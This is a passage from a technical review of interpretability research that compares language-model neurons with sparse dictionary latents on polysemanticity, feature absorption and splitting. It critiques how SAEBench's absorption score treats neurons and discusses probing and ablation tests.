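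The same study found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that appear to have a single meaning. One fires on French text and another on code in the programming language Go. Setting such a neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting text of that kind and barely affected its predictions on other text. Gurnee and colleagues still hesitate to call these neurons monosemantic, since a random sample of text could easily miss a very rare second concept.

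Later studies try to quantify polysemanticity. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to describe the passages that strongly activate a neuron. The system breaks the description into single conditions, groups similar ones and counts the groups. They found about 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

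These counts are rough because they depend on how the system groups conditions and which passages it is given, and they leave out anything that activates a neuron only weakly. Even after several rounds of revision, activations predicted from the descriptions correlated with the real ones at only 0.39 to 0.66. It's hard to say whether neurons in Llama really respond to twice as many concepts as those in Gemma.

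Two measures from research on image models don't use written descriptions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) groups the images that activate a neuron, adds up the image vectors in each group, and scores the neuron by how much the sums differ. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, multiply three scores, so a neuron needs a high value on all of them to count as strongly polysemantic: how cleanly its top images form clusters, how well the clusters match labelled categories, and how much the clusters differ in meaning. In the image classifier ResNet-50, later layers scored much higher than earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues found the most superposition in the early layers of language models, so the ResNet-50 pattern may not hold for language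 models.

All these measures need a rule for what counts as one concept. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money could be responding to two meanings or to one word. For this reason, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that word identity confounds measures of superposition. In its 12-layer models, which include GPT-2 and BERT, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer clearly distinguished senses of a word. Some neurons that look polysemantic may be responding to the word itself.

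### Concepts in groups of neurons

If a neuron responds to several concepts, its activation alone doesn't identify which one is present. A model can resolve this by combining neurons whose other concepts differ. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security" and on many other things. The sum of the three activations separated that phrase almost perfectly from all the other word combinations the researchers observed.

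Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, search for such groups without labels. They record the activation of every neuron in a layer on many tokens, arrange the results in a matrix $A$, and approximate it as a product:

$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a weighted group of neurons, and $Y$ gives the strength of each group on each token. The method keeps only the largest weights in each group, so each group contains a small share of the layer's neurons.

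The groups for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. The researchers tested both kinds in GPT-2 Large by amplifying them while the model continued the words "I think that". Amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Thursday's own neurons raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed the scores for the other days by −1.7 to +0.6.

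This is evidence that neurons can represent a hierarchy without absorption. The core corresponds to the parent concept, "day of the week", and belongs to the group for every individual day. In a dictionary with absorption, the latent for Thursday would fire without the parent latent and supply the parent's direction as well as its own. However, the result covers only one family of concepts, and a single core neuron could still fail to fire in some cases that the rest of the core covers.

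Shafran and colleagues also repeated the factorization with fewer and fewer groups. Groups for single days merged into broader ones, such as a group for the weekend, and then into one for days in general. They see this as the reverse of feature splitting, and suggest that splitting in dictionaries may reflect how the model combines neurons rather than a by-product of dictionary training. That is plausible, but they chose the number of groups at each step, just as anyone training a dictionary chooses its width. The experiment shows that the layer's activity can be described at several levels of detail, but not that the model favors one of them.

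### The argument that neurons cannot absorb or split concepts

Ye and colleagues say that neurons "tend to avoid feature overlapping" and connect this with their better absorption scores. A stronger claim would be that neurons cannot have these faults at all. The argument for it might go as follows:

1. Absorption comes from an objective that rewards sparsity.
2. Language models train their neurons under no such objective.
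3. A layer has a fixed number of neurons, so there is no wider version of it in which one neuron's concept could divide.
4. Neurons therefore cannot absorb or split concepts.

The conclusion doesn't follow unless a sparsity objective is the only possible cause of absorption. As the proof by Chanin and colleagues implies, without a penalty on activity, absorption neither improves nor worsens the training objective. A neuron for "short" could add the S direction to a layer's output while the neuron for S stayed inactive, and the model's predictions would be the same as long as the layer's total output was the same. Neurons also meet the other two conditions for absorption, since language contains many hierarchies and each neuron has separate input and output directions.

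#### Sparsity without a penalty

Ordinary training doesn't penalize a model for active neurons, but their activations are often sparse anyway. Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted the activations of a typical neuron in Gemma 3 4B and found a sharp peak at zero with long tails on both sides. A neuron for S would therefore be near zero on most tokens, but this doesn't mean that training suppresses it specifically when a narrower neuron is active. Most of the values near zero are not exactly zero, so a researcher has to choose a threshold below which the neuron counts as inactive.

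Some models do restrict how many neurons can contribute to a layer's output. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), each MLP layer's output is by design a sum of only $K$ neurons' output directions. Looking for absorption there would be a good test of the argument, because the units are neurons but only a limited number can contribute at once, as in a sparse dictionary.

Mixture-of-experts models divide each MLP layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 92,224 neurons in a layer, across one expert that is always on and 128 that the router chooses from. The router picks eight, so only 7,744 neurons, about 8%, can respond to any given token. If a neuron for S is in one expert and the router sends "short" to others, that neuron cannot activate, and neurons in the selected experts may supply the letter instead. This effect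 of routing would look just like absorption.

Researchers can also set active neurons to zero themselves by keeping only the top $k$. Suppose they keep ten, as Ye and colleagues did. If a neuron for S has an activation of 3 on "short" and ten other neurons have activations above 3, the selection sets the S neuron to zero even though it contributed to the model's real output. If one of those ten also points towards S, the case would resemble absorption. Anyone who finds such a gap should check whether it remains when all the layer's neurons are kept.

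#### Width across models

Each model's layers come in only one width, but width varies greatly between models. Gemma 3 1B has 6,912 neurons per layer and Gemma 3 27B has 21,504. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584, about half the 262,144 latents of a typical transcoder.

Gurnee and colleagues think that neurons do split as models grow. Some simple properties of text needed more neurons in larger Pythia models than in smaller ones. They suggest that a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. This evidence is weaker than the evidence that dictionary features split, because researchers can train a narrow and a wide dictionary on the same activations, but a larger language model has different activations as well as more neurons.

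Models with more neurons may also have more specialized ones. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the neuron in the first six layers that best detected the phrase, then checked whether the phrase appeared in the passage that most activated that neuron. It did for 0.0% of phrases in Gemma 3 4B and 0.6% in Qwen 3 4B, but for 20.1% in the routed experts of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They call the result preliminary because it comes from a single mixture-of-experts model. If it holds more widely, such models would contain many units as narrow as the latent for "short", which absorption can't occur without.

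### Three cases

The difference between the cause of absorption and its symptom becomes clearer with particular neurons.

#### A neuron that fires on every S-word except "short"

This neuron has the same gap as latent 6510, but the gap counts as absorption only if another neuron in the layer adds the S direction on "short" and removing that contribution affects the model's answer.

A gap in a neuron's firing is weaker evidence of absorption than a gap in a latent's. A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole activation, so if the latent for S doesn't fire, another latent must supply the letter or the reconstruction will be worse. An MLP layer only adds to the residual stream, which may already contain the first letter from the token's embedding, so other neurons may not need to supply it.

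Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron with a gap of this kind in Pythia 6.9B, the largest model they studied. It fires on most verbs but not on passive ones. A neuron in the layer before it fires on all passive verbs and some neighboring words. "Passive verb" is a child of "verb", so the pair resembles absorption. But the two neurons are in different layers, and the researchers didn't test whether the passive neuron supplies a general "verb" direction. The first neuron also doesn't fire on some other kinds of verb, so it may represent a category that standard grammar doesn't name.

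#### A neuron that fires on S-words and dates

This neuron is polysemantic, but it has absorbed nothing, since it fires on every word that starts with S. The absorption test would detect no problem, because it covers only tokens that start with S and so excludes the neuron's false positives.

#### A concept spread over fifty neurons

If all fifty neurons fire together on every S-word, the code is distributed, and no neuron has a gap because none represented the concept alone. If each fires on a different fiftieth of the S-words, the concept is split among them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest distinguishing these cases by checking which neurons fire together. In their example, a model might represent athletes with one neuron per sport, and only one of these would fire on each name.

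An absorption score could easily be misleading for the distributed code. Suppose the activation has a projection of 10 onto the S direction, and each of 50 neurons contributes 0.2. If k-sparse probing selects five as the main neurons, they contribute 1 and the other 45 contribute 9. With SAEBench's published settings, the score would be $9/(9+1)=0.9$, although no neuron has taken over another's function.

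The claim that absorption has no neuron counterpart is therefore mostly right about the cause, at least for ordinary models with intact layers, because their training does not reward neurons for staying inactive. But the claim is wrong about the symptom, because a neuron can miss part of its concept while another neuron responds to that part. This would mislead anyone relying on the first neuron, just as absorption does with a latent, though how often it happens has to be measured.

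### Putting both faults on one scale

Precision and recall apply to any unit that is either on or off, so they can describe both polysemanticity and absorption. A neuron that fires on all 100 S-words in a sample and also on 100 dates would detect S-words with 50% precision and 100% recall, giving an F1 of 0.67. A latent that fires only on S-words but misses 20 of the 100 because of absorption would have 100% precision and 80% recall, giving an F1 of 0.89.

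The latent does better here, but the result depends on how severe each fault is:

| Unit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron for S-words and equally common dates | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Neuron for S-words and dates a tenth as common | 91% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Neuron for S-words and four other equally common concepts | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Latent with 20% of S-words absorbed | 100% | 80% | 0.89 |
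| Latent with 80% of S-words absorbed | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |

A neuron that fires on five equally common concepts has the same F1 for one of them as a latent that no longer fires on 80% of its concept's occurrences. But a monitor built on the neuron would raise four false alarms for every correct one, while one built on the latent would miss four cases out of five.

Neuron activations vary in strength, so the result also depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. A higher threshold removes weak activations, which usually raises precision and lowers recall. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons have clearer meanings at their strongest activations than across their full range, so a higher threshold could help, but not for every neuron. Some unrelated phrases activated Gurnee and colleagues' "social security" neurons more strongly than "social security" did, and a high threshold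 would remove "social security" before those phrases.

Precision is also harder to measure than recall. Measuring recall requires only examples of the concept, whereas precision depends on what else is in the test data. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score.

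The first-letter test has a similar blind spot, because it uses only tokens made of English letters. A neuron that fires on S-words and on years such as "1998" would have perfect precision on this test. To measure its false alarms, researchers would need negative examples from ordinary text, with years and other non-words in their usual proportions.

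## What happens when neurons take the absorption test

The SAEBench software can score units that were not trained as a dictionary. According to its documentation page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a custom entry needs only a function that encodes activations, a function that decodes them and a few settings. In October 2025, Ye and colleagues used this to score a model's own neurons as if they were latents. The neurons did better on the absorption test than any dictionary, with a score that rounds to zero.

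### Entering neurons as latents

In their setup, the code encodes an activation by feeding it into an MLP layer and reading the neurons after the nonlinearity and any gating. It decodes by running the second half of the layer and returning the layer's output, and neither step needs training.

Ye and colleagues tested several versions of the neurons. The plain version uses every neuron in the layer, and the top-k version keeps only the ten activations with the largest absolute values on each token. Each also has a normalized version, which rescales every neuron's output vector to length 1 and multiplies its activation by the original length. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 3 becomes one with an activation of 6 and an output vector of length 1. This leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged but makes its activation comparable to a latent's, since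 dictionaries usually fix output directions at length 1. Normalizing barely changed the scores because the lengths were already similar across neurons.

They ran these versions on every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M. For comparison, they used dictionaries that other researchers had trained. The autoencoders all reconstruct MLP outputs and have about 16,000 latents for the Gemma models and 32,000 for Llama. Transcoders were available only for Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2. The Gemma dictionaries have an L0 of roughly 100. As a control, they also scored neurons with random weights.

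### The scores

The main results come from a middle layer in each of two models. Lower scores are better, because Ye and colleagues don't reverse the absorption score the way SAEBench does in its charts.

| Absorption score | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.087 ± 0.173 | 0.097 ± 0.332 |
| Transcoder | 0.025 ± 0.116 | none available |
| Neurons | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.000 ± 0.001 |
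| Top-10 neurons | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.000 ± 0.001 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.007 ± 0.013 | 0.002 ± 0.006 |

The paper describes the ± figures as two standard errors of the mean, but they look more like two standard deviations, which would describe how much the letters differ from one another. The figures are too large to be two standard errors if each score is an average over the 26 letters. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.087 vary most when each one is either 0 or 1, and even then two standard errors would be only about 0.11. If the paper's description were right, the autoencoders' scores would be indistinguishable from zero, and there would be no difference to explain. If the figures are two standard deviations, the standard error for the Gemma autoencoder is about 0.017, and its score is clearly higher than the neurons'.

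On most other metrics, the dictionaries did slightly better than the neurons. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, where higher is better in every row:

| Metric | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Neurons | Top-10 neurons | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
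| RAVEL, other attributes unchanged | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | not reported |
| RAVEL, target attribute changed | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | not reported |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

Pruning the layer to the top ten neurons per token made the neurons easier to describe but worse for probing. The same happened in Llama, where pruning raised the neurons' automated interpretability score from 0.751 to 0.807 and lowered their probing score from 0.876 to 0.832. Llama's autoencoder scored 0.817 on interpretability and 0.879 on probing.

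Ye and colleagues give more weight to RAVEL than to SCR, whose scores ranged from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many units they removed. But the RAVEL results don't distinguish the units well either. An edit that does nothing leaves every other attribute unchanged, so the high scores for preserving other attributes may only reflect the near-total failure to change the target attribute.

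A small human evaluation also found little difference. One of the researchers looked at 50 randomly chosen units of each kind, without knowing which kind each was, and sorted them by whether they responded to a surface pattern, a broader concept or nothing recognizable.

| Units | Surface pattern | Broader concept | Not interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top-10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
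| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

With a single judge and 50 units per group, only the transcoder's lead in this table is large enough to take seriously, and most of that lead comes from surface patterns. The results support the conclusion on Ye and colleagues' project page that neurons and dictionaries are about equally interpretable by these measures. Absorption is one of the few areas where Ye and colleagues claim a clear advantage for neurons.

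### The explanation that neurons overlap less

Ye and colleagues argue that neurons have low absorption scores because a simple concept is spread across fewer neurons than latents, which makes the neurons less redundant.

This explanation treats absorption as a count of the units a concept is split into, as does the paper's main text when it introduces the metric. That count is a different quantity, which SAEBench reports separately as the number of main latents. The uppercase and lowercase latents for L give a count of two with no absorption. There could be a lot of absorption with a count of one, if a single latent fails on many L-words. The paper's appendix correctly describes the metric as a measure of how much other units make up for the main ones.

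A low absorption score therefore doesn't show that neurons represent a letter compactly. Under some versions of the rule, fifty neurons that fire together on S-words could score zero, and so could one neuron that detects them by itself. The number of main neurons would be a more relevant measure of compactness, though it also rises when a second neuron only cancels the first one's false positives.

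If neurons divided concepts among fewer units than latents do, zeroing the 20 neurons most relevant to an unwanted cue should remove more of the cue, as measured by SCR, than zeroing 20 latents. Zeroing neurons removed less in both models, scoring 0.041 against 0.170 for latents in Gemma and 0.048 against 0.219 in Llama. SCR is too noisy for these results to refute the explanation, but they are hard to reconcile with neurons being less redundant than latents.

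### Random weights also score near zero

The control with random weights is a more serious problem for the explanation. Its neurons had absorption scores of 0.007 in Gemma and 0.002 in Llama, much closer to the trained neurons' scores than to the autoencoders'. These neurons were never trained, so they could not have learned to avoid overlap.

Neurons can score well because the benchmark doesn't check whether any unit tracks the letter. For absorption to occur, there must be a unit that tracks the letter and another that takes over part of its role. The benchmark ranks the units, trains a probe on the best one and treats it as the main unit, even if it hardly detects the letter. A layer with no letter detectors can then pass because no other unit contributes enough of the letter's direction to count as a replacement.

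It isn't entirely clear which parts of the model were random in this control. The paper's text refers to randomly initialized language models, but the caption of its results table refers to randomly initialized MLP layers. In a fully random model, the vector for "snake" has no connection with its spelling. A probe could memorize the training tokens but would do little better than chance on new ones, so the score would be an average over the few tokens it happened to guess correctly. If only the MLP layers were random, the trained embeddings could still supply the first letter and the probe would work normally, which would make this the more informative control.

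Karvonen and colleagues had already compared dictionaries trained on a random and a fully trained copy of Pythia-1B. The trained model's dictionaries generally scored much better, except on targeted probe perturbation. But they advise caution about comparing the two models, because probes on a random model start from a much lower accuracy. Ye and colleagues tested only neurons in their random condition. It would help to train a dictionary on the same random network. If it scored around 0.09, the absorption in the ordinary autoencoder could come entirely from training for sparsity rather than from what the language model has learned.

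SAEBench has produced a misleadingly low absorption score before. In its first release, in December 2024, autoencoders with the original ReLU design seemed to have less absorption than the others. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their training, the same design had the most absorption. They now think the early scores were low because many of the latents were dead, meaning that they never fired and so could neither absorb nor detect anything.

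### Scoring a layer by hand

The score of a layer of neurons depends heavily on which version of the rule is used. Suppose that on the word "snake", a layer's output has a projection of 10 onto the probe direction for S. The main neuron contributes 1. Another 300 neurons contribute 0.1 each, and 210 more subtract 0.1 each, which gives $1+30-21=10$.

The formula in the SAEBench paper, with its published settings, counts every positive contribution from a neuron other than the main one:

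$$\frac{A}{A+M}=\frac{30}{30+1}=\frac{30}{31}\approx 0.97.$$

This is almost the worst possible score, although no neuron has taken over from another.

A stricter rule might count absorption only when the main neuron is inactive and one other neuron supplies at least 40% of the projection. The same layer then scores 0 because it meets neither condition. The main neuron is active, and no other neuron supplies more than 1% of the projection.

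Pruning the layer changes the reason for the result but not the result. Suppose the main neuron isn't among the ten that remain, that six of those ten contribute 0.5 each, and that the other four subtract 0.5 each. The pruned layer has lost nine tenths of the projection. The published formula gives $3/(3+0)=1$, and the strict rule still gives 0, because no single neuron supplies more than 5% of the original projection. Only a case like that of a typical absorbing latent gets the same answer from both rules:

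| Units on "snake" | From the main unit | Positive contributions from others | Negative contributions | Published formula | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 1 | 30, from 300 neurons | −21 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Top-10 neurons | 0 | 3, from six neurons | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dictionary with a "snake" latent | 0 | 9, from one latent | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The strict rule works as intended in the last row, where it finds a latent that has absorbed the letter. But in the second row it gives a perfect score to units that have mostly stopped responding to the letter. Someone using the main neuron to detect S-words would miss "snake" in the second row, just as in the third.

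### Which version of the rule gave the zeros

In the appendix that defines their metrics, Ye and colleagues give the formula for the absorption fraction and state that they used the default hyperparameters, but they don't specify which of the software's outputs they used. The software reports both an absorption fraction and an all-or-nothing rate of full absorption, so readers have to infer which one it was from the scores.

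With or without pruning, the formula with the published settings almost certainly didn't produce the average score of 0.000. Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons in a layer, and about half of them would push towards any given direction by chance. Every token on which the main neurons fell short would therefore have thousands of small positive contributions, and the average score would be high. Even with pruning, a token would score 1 if the main neurons were inactive and just one of the ten remaining neurons pushed towards the letter.

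Plain neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so if the software counts absorption only when the main units are completely inactive, it can hardly ever count any in plain neurons. This is a natural explanation for their results. The person who judged the units in the human evaluation noticed something similar about plain neurons. When asked to guess where each unit came from, they recognized plain neurons 86% of the time, mainly because the activations were small and varied a lot, but recognized every other kind at most 28% of the time.

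However, that can't be the whole explanation. Only ten neurons are active on each token in the top-k version, so its main neurons must be silent most of the time, and it scored 0.000 too. The results for models of different sizes also count against it. Ye and colleagues scored the plain neurons of seven Pythia models:

| Neurons per layer | Absorption score, all neurons | Absorption score, top-10 neurons |
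|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| 3,072 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 4,096 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 8,192 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 10,240 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 16,384 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 20,480 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

In the smallest model, neurons scored 0.060, not far below the Gemma autoencoder's score, so they can register absorption on this test even without pruning. Either the rule does not require a neuron to be exactly silent, or the software treats negative activations as silent, which would let plain neurons meet the condition often.

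The most likely explanation for all the scores is that the software counts absorption only when one or a few units supply a large share of the letter's direction. A neuron in a large layer seldom supplies that much, whether or not the main neurons are active. Both the full absorption rate and an absorption fraction with stricter limits than the published ones could have this requirement, so we can't tell from the scores which output the researchers used. The software saves both for every letter, and publishing them side by side would show which it was.

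This would also explain why the score falls as models grow. Smaller layers spread the computation over fewer neurons, and the neurons' directions overlap more by chance. The cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.044 in the 512-dimensional residual stream of the smallest Pythia model and about 0.014 in the 5,120-dimensional residual stream of the largest. A neuron in the small model can therefore contribute noticeably to the direction for S even if it is unrelated to the letter. Ye and colleagues list absorption as one of the few metrics that improve with layer size, but the improvement may come more from this geometry than from better neurons.

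The source of the probe direction is a further complication. Unlike an autoencoder, an MLP layer only adds to the residual stream, which may already include the letter. Karvonen and colleagues trained their probes on the residual stream, and the appendix on neurons doesn't mention a different location. If the neurons were measured against the whole stream, each would have to supply a large share of a total that the layer didn't produce, so a score of zero would be even easier to obtain. The same applies to the transcoder and could partly explain why it scored lower than the autoencoder.

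If this account is right, a score of 0.000 means that individual neurons rarely supplied much of a letter's direction when the main neurons supplied too little of it. This could happen if the main neurons detect the letter very well, if the letter is spread thinly over hundreds of neurons, or if it has largely disappeared from a pruned layer.

### Whether the comparison is fair

One objection to the comparison is that it tests neurons for absorption, which they are unlikely to show, rather than for their best-known fault. A neuron's score doesn't suffer if it also fires on tokens that don't begin with the letter, because the test includes only tokens that do. Nor would the score suffer if information about the letter were spread over so many neurons that none was useful alone. For example, the top-10 neurons have a perfect absorption score, but in sparse probing they did worse than an unpruned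 layer with random weights (0.768 against 0.798).

By this argument, a low absorption score should count in a unit's favor only if the unit also detects its concept reasonably well. A latent with an F1 of 0.8 and some absorption is more useful than a neuron with an F1 of 0.3 and none. The benchmark already trains a probe on the main units, so reporting the probe's F1 next to the absorption score would take no extra work.

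The argument for the comparison is that a dictionary is meant to help researchers understand the model, and absorption is a distortion that the dictionary adds. When the latent for S fails to fire on "short", the gap comes from training for sparsity and may not correspond to anything in the language model. A neuron is part of the model, so its gaps are facts about the model. Researchers who work with neurons avoid this source of error, and it seems reasonable for a benchmark to record that. Ye and colleagues argue along these lines that if the two methods are about equally interpretable, researchers should prefer the simpler one. Neurons need no extra training and can't introduce features that the layer lacks.

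Ye and colleagues also looked for evidence that a transcoder's latents differ from the neurons they replace. In layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, they compared each latent's output direction with those of all the neurons. Only 527 of the 16,384 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some neuron, while 10,835 had none above 0.3. Some of the unmatched latents were meaningful, since 14 in a sample of 50 responded to a recognizable concept. The transcoder may have separated the neurons' mixed contents into simpler parts, with some absorption as a side effect, or it may have invented features that the layer doesn't use. Ye and colleagues say they can't tell from their analysis which is true. We would expect a mismatch if the neurons are polysemantic, so the mismatch alone isn't evidence of distortion.

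Even if absorption is a real drawback of using dictionaries, the gap between 0.087 and 0.000 is a poor estimate of its size, because the gap depends on which dictionary is compared with the neurons. The transcoder has the same width as the autoencoder and a similar L0, but less than a third of its absorption score. Dvořák also found, in another Gemma layer, that absorption falls steeply as L0 rises, so a denser autoencoder would presumably have narrowed the gap. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they used dictionaries of one fixed width and that researchers should examine more configurations. SAE Bench advises testing dictionaries over a range of L0 values, but no one can do this with an intact layer. Its L0 is in the thousands, far above that of any dictionary in the comparison, and the top-10 version reaches a low L0 only by discarding most of the layer's output.

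A third position is that nobody should use absorption to compare dictionaries with neurons. Karvonen and colleagues call the metric "diagnostic in nature", in contrast to tasks that are useful in themselves, and they write in their announcement of the benchmark that most of its metrics are meant for comparing autoencoders on the same model. A diagnostic can rank the things it was made for well but be uninformative about anything else. The score of 0.087 would then be useful for comparing the Gemma autoencoder with other autoencoders, while the neurons' 0.000 would mean only that the diagnostic doesn't apply to them.

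The benchmark's own charts complicate this position, because they include a baseline that isn't a sparse dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues run principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and score each direction as if it were a latent. Like an intact layer of neurons, this baseline reconstructs the activations perfectly and has a very high L0. It serves as a reference point, giving a rough idea of how dense units score when they haven't been trained to be sparse.

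Charts of absorption could use neurons in the same way, alongside neurons with random weights. This would fit the more modest claim on the Ye and colleagues conference poster, which presents neurons as a simple but strong baseline and leaves absorption out of its chart of scores. That claim rests mainly on probing, automated interpretability and the human evaluation, so it doesn't need the absorption result. But without that result, neurons' clearest remaining advantage in the benchmark is perfect reconstruction, which they have by definition.

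## Tests that ask the same question of neurons and latents

Neurons can pass the absorption test without detecting any letters, so comparing them with latents requires tests that either kind of unit could fail. Researchers have scored both as detectors of labelled concepts, as targets for ablation, as parts of circuits and as replacements for a whole layer. None of these tests is equally sensitive to absorption, splitting and polysemanticity.

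### What a common test needs

The neurons and latents should come from the same place in the model. A transcoder is the best match for neurons because it has the same input and output as their layer. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream describes everything that earlier layers have added to it, so it may have a latent for a first letter even if the neurons never process that information.

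The neurons and latents should also have a similar L0. A probe gets thousands of nonzero activations per token from an intact layer, but perhaps 50 from a dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping only the largest neuron activations on each token, about 64 of them, and treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. This pruning can itself create gaps, so the intact layer should be scored too.

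Researchers should state how many units they could choose from and how many the test used. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units after the split by sign, but Google's transcoders for it have about 262,000 latents. A search through the larger set is more likely to find a unit that fits a concept by luck. But a concept split among ten latents will look weak in a test that uses only one.

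Random controls show how much of a score comes from something other than learning. In Ye and colleagues' probing test, for example, neurons with random weights scored not far below trained ones. Ablation tests need a different control, removing the same number of randomly chosen units, because removing any large set does some damage.

Finally, the test must count both the misses that absorption causes and the false alarms that polysemanticity causes.

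### Probing for labelled concepts

k-sparse probing is the most obvious candidate, because it needs only activations and labels. Karvonen and colleagues included a useful baseline in SAEBench. They probed raw channels of the residual stream, which are the individual numbers in the activation vector, and got an accuracy of about 0.65. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so there is little reason for a channel to line up with a concept. A score of 0.65 is roughly what arbitrary axes can achieve, and the scores of neurons and latents mean little unless they are clearly higher. The principal components that Karvonen and colleagues also scored are another reference point of this kind.

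Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a larger comparison with 113 yes-or-no tasks, covering subjects such as sentiment, programming code, language and toxicity. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. These are four of their nine pairings of a model with a dictionary:

| Model | One neuron | One latent | 16 neurons | 16 latents | Tasks won by one neuron / one latent / tied |
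|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 | 79 / 15 / 19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 70 / 18 / 25 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.864 | 0.819 | 0.909 | 0.890 | 79 / 15 / 19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 | 87 / 8 / 18 |

Neurons had the higher average in all nine pairings, although there were fewer neurons than latents to choose from. The paper's other summary of these tasks shows smaller leads, from 0.011 to 0.071. The comparison may favor neurons, because their L0 may not have matched that of the latents. The main text describes the neurons as pruned, but the appendix describes ordinary activations split by sign, and one caption describes the neurons as dense. The safest conclusion is that neurons are at least about as good as transcoder latents on these tasks.

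#### Why a high score can mislead

AUC treats misses and false alarms differently from precision and recall. Suppose that a latent fires on 80% of positive examples and on no negative ones. It ranks 80% of the pairs correctly and ties on the rest, so its AUC is $0.8+0.2/2=0.9$. A neuron that fires equally strongly on every positive example and on a share $f$ of the negatives has an AUC of

$$(1-f)+\frac{f}{2}=1-\frac{f}{2}.$$

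The neuron's AUC would fall to 0.9 only if it fired on 20% of the negatives. If the concept occurs on 1% of tokens in ordinary text, such a neuron fires wrongly about 20 times for every correct detection. Its AUC is still as high as that of a latent that fires only when the concept is present.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a real example of the problem in the tasks where transcoders did better, which were consistently about pairs of words, such as "social security". They built 1,500 more of these tasks, each with negative examples that contained only one of the two words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.891 and the best single latent 0.988. With eight units of each kind, the gap almost disappeared (0.991 for neurons and 0.996 for latents).

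They then looked at the passage that most strongly activated each selected unit. For Gemma 3 4B, the passage contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the latents and 0.0% of the neurons. The neurons' activations carried information about the phrases, but none of the neurons responded most strongly to its phrase. A probe for "social security" might use a neuron that responds weakly to government programs in general.

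The 75.6% figure is not typical of transcoders. In Qwen 3 4B, the phrase appeared for 21.7% of latents from a Matryoshka transcoder and 0.6% of neurons. A standard transcoder for the same model had a similar AUC but matched only 2.6% of phrases. The advantage over neurons therefore depends heavily on how the dictionary was trained, which the AUC doesn't reflect.

#### How the faults affect probing

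Absorption lowers the score of a probe that uses one unit if the examples include cases where the unit fails to fire. Splitting also lowers it, but a probe that uses more units (a larger $k$) can recover most of the loss by combining the units that the concept was split across. Polysemanticity lowers the score only if the negative examples include the neuron's other concepts.

Checking the strongest passage exposes polysemantic neurons, but it can't detect absorption, because a latent could fail to fire on most instances of a phrase and still have the phrase in its top passage. The check also favors very specific units. A latent for "social security" passes easily, even if it fires in place of a more general latent for government programs.

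### Ablation tests and the 2026 audit

Unlike probing, ablation can show whether a unit affects the model's behavior. SAEBench has two suitable tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Both zero selected units and measure the effect on classifiers.

In principle, these tests could detect all three faults. Splitting and absorption can leave part of the targeted concept in latents that the test doesn't zero. Zeroing a polysemantic neuron also removes other concepts. TPP penalizes this damage if it affects the other classes in the test, and SCR penalizes it if it affects the classifier's intended task. Neither penalizes damage to an unrelated concept such as dates.

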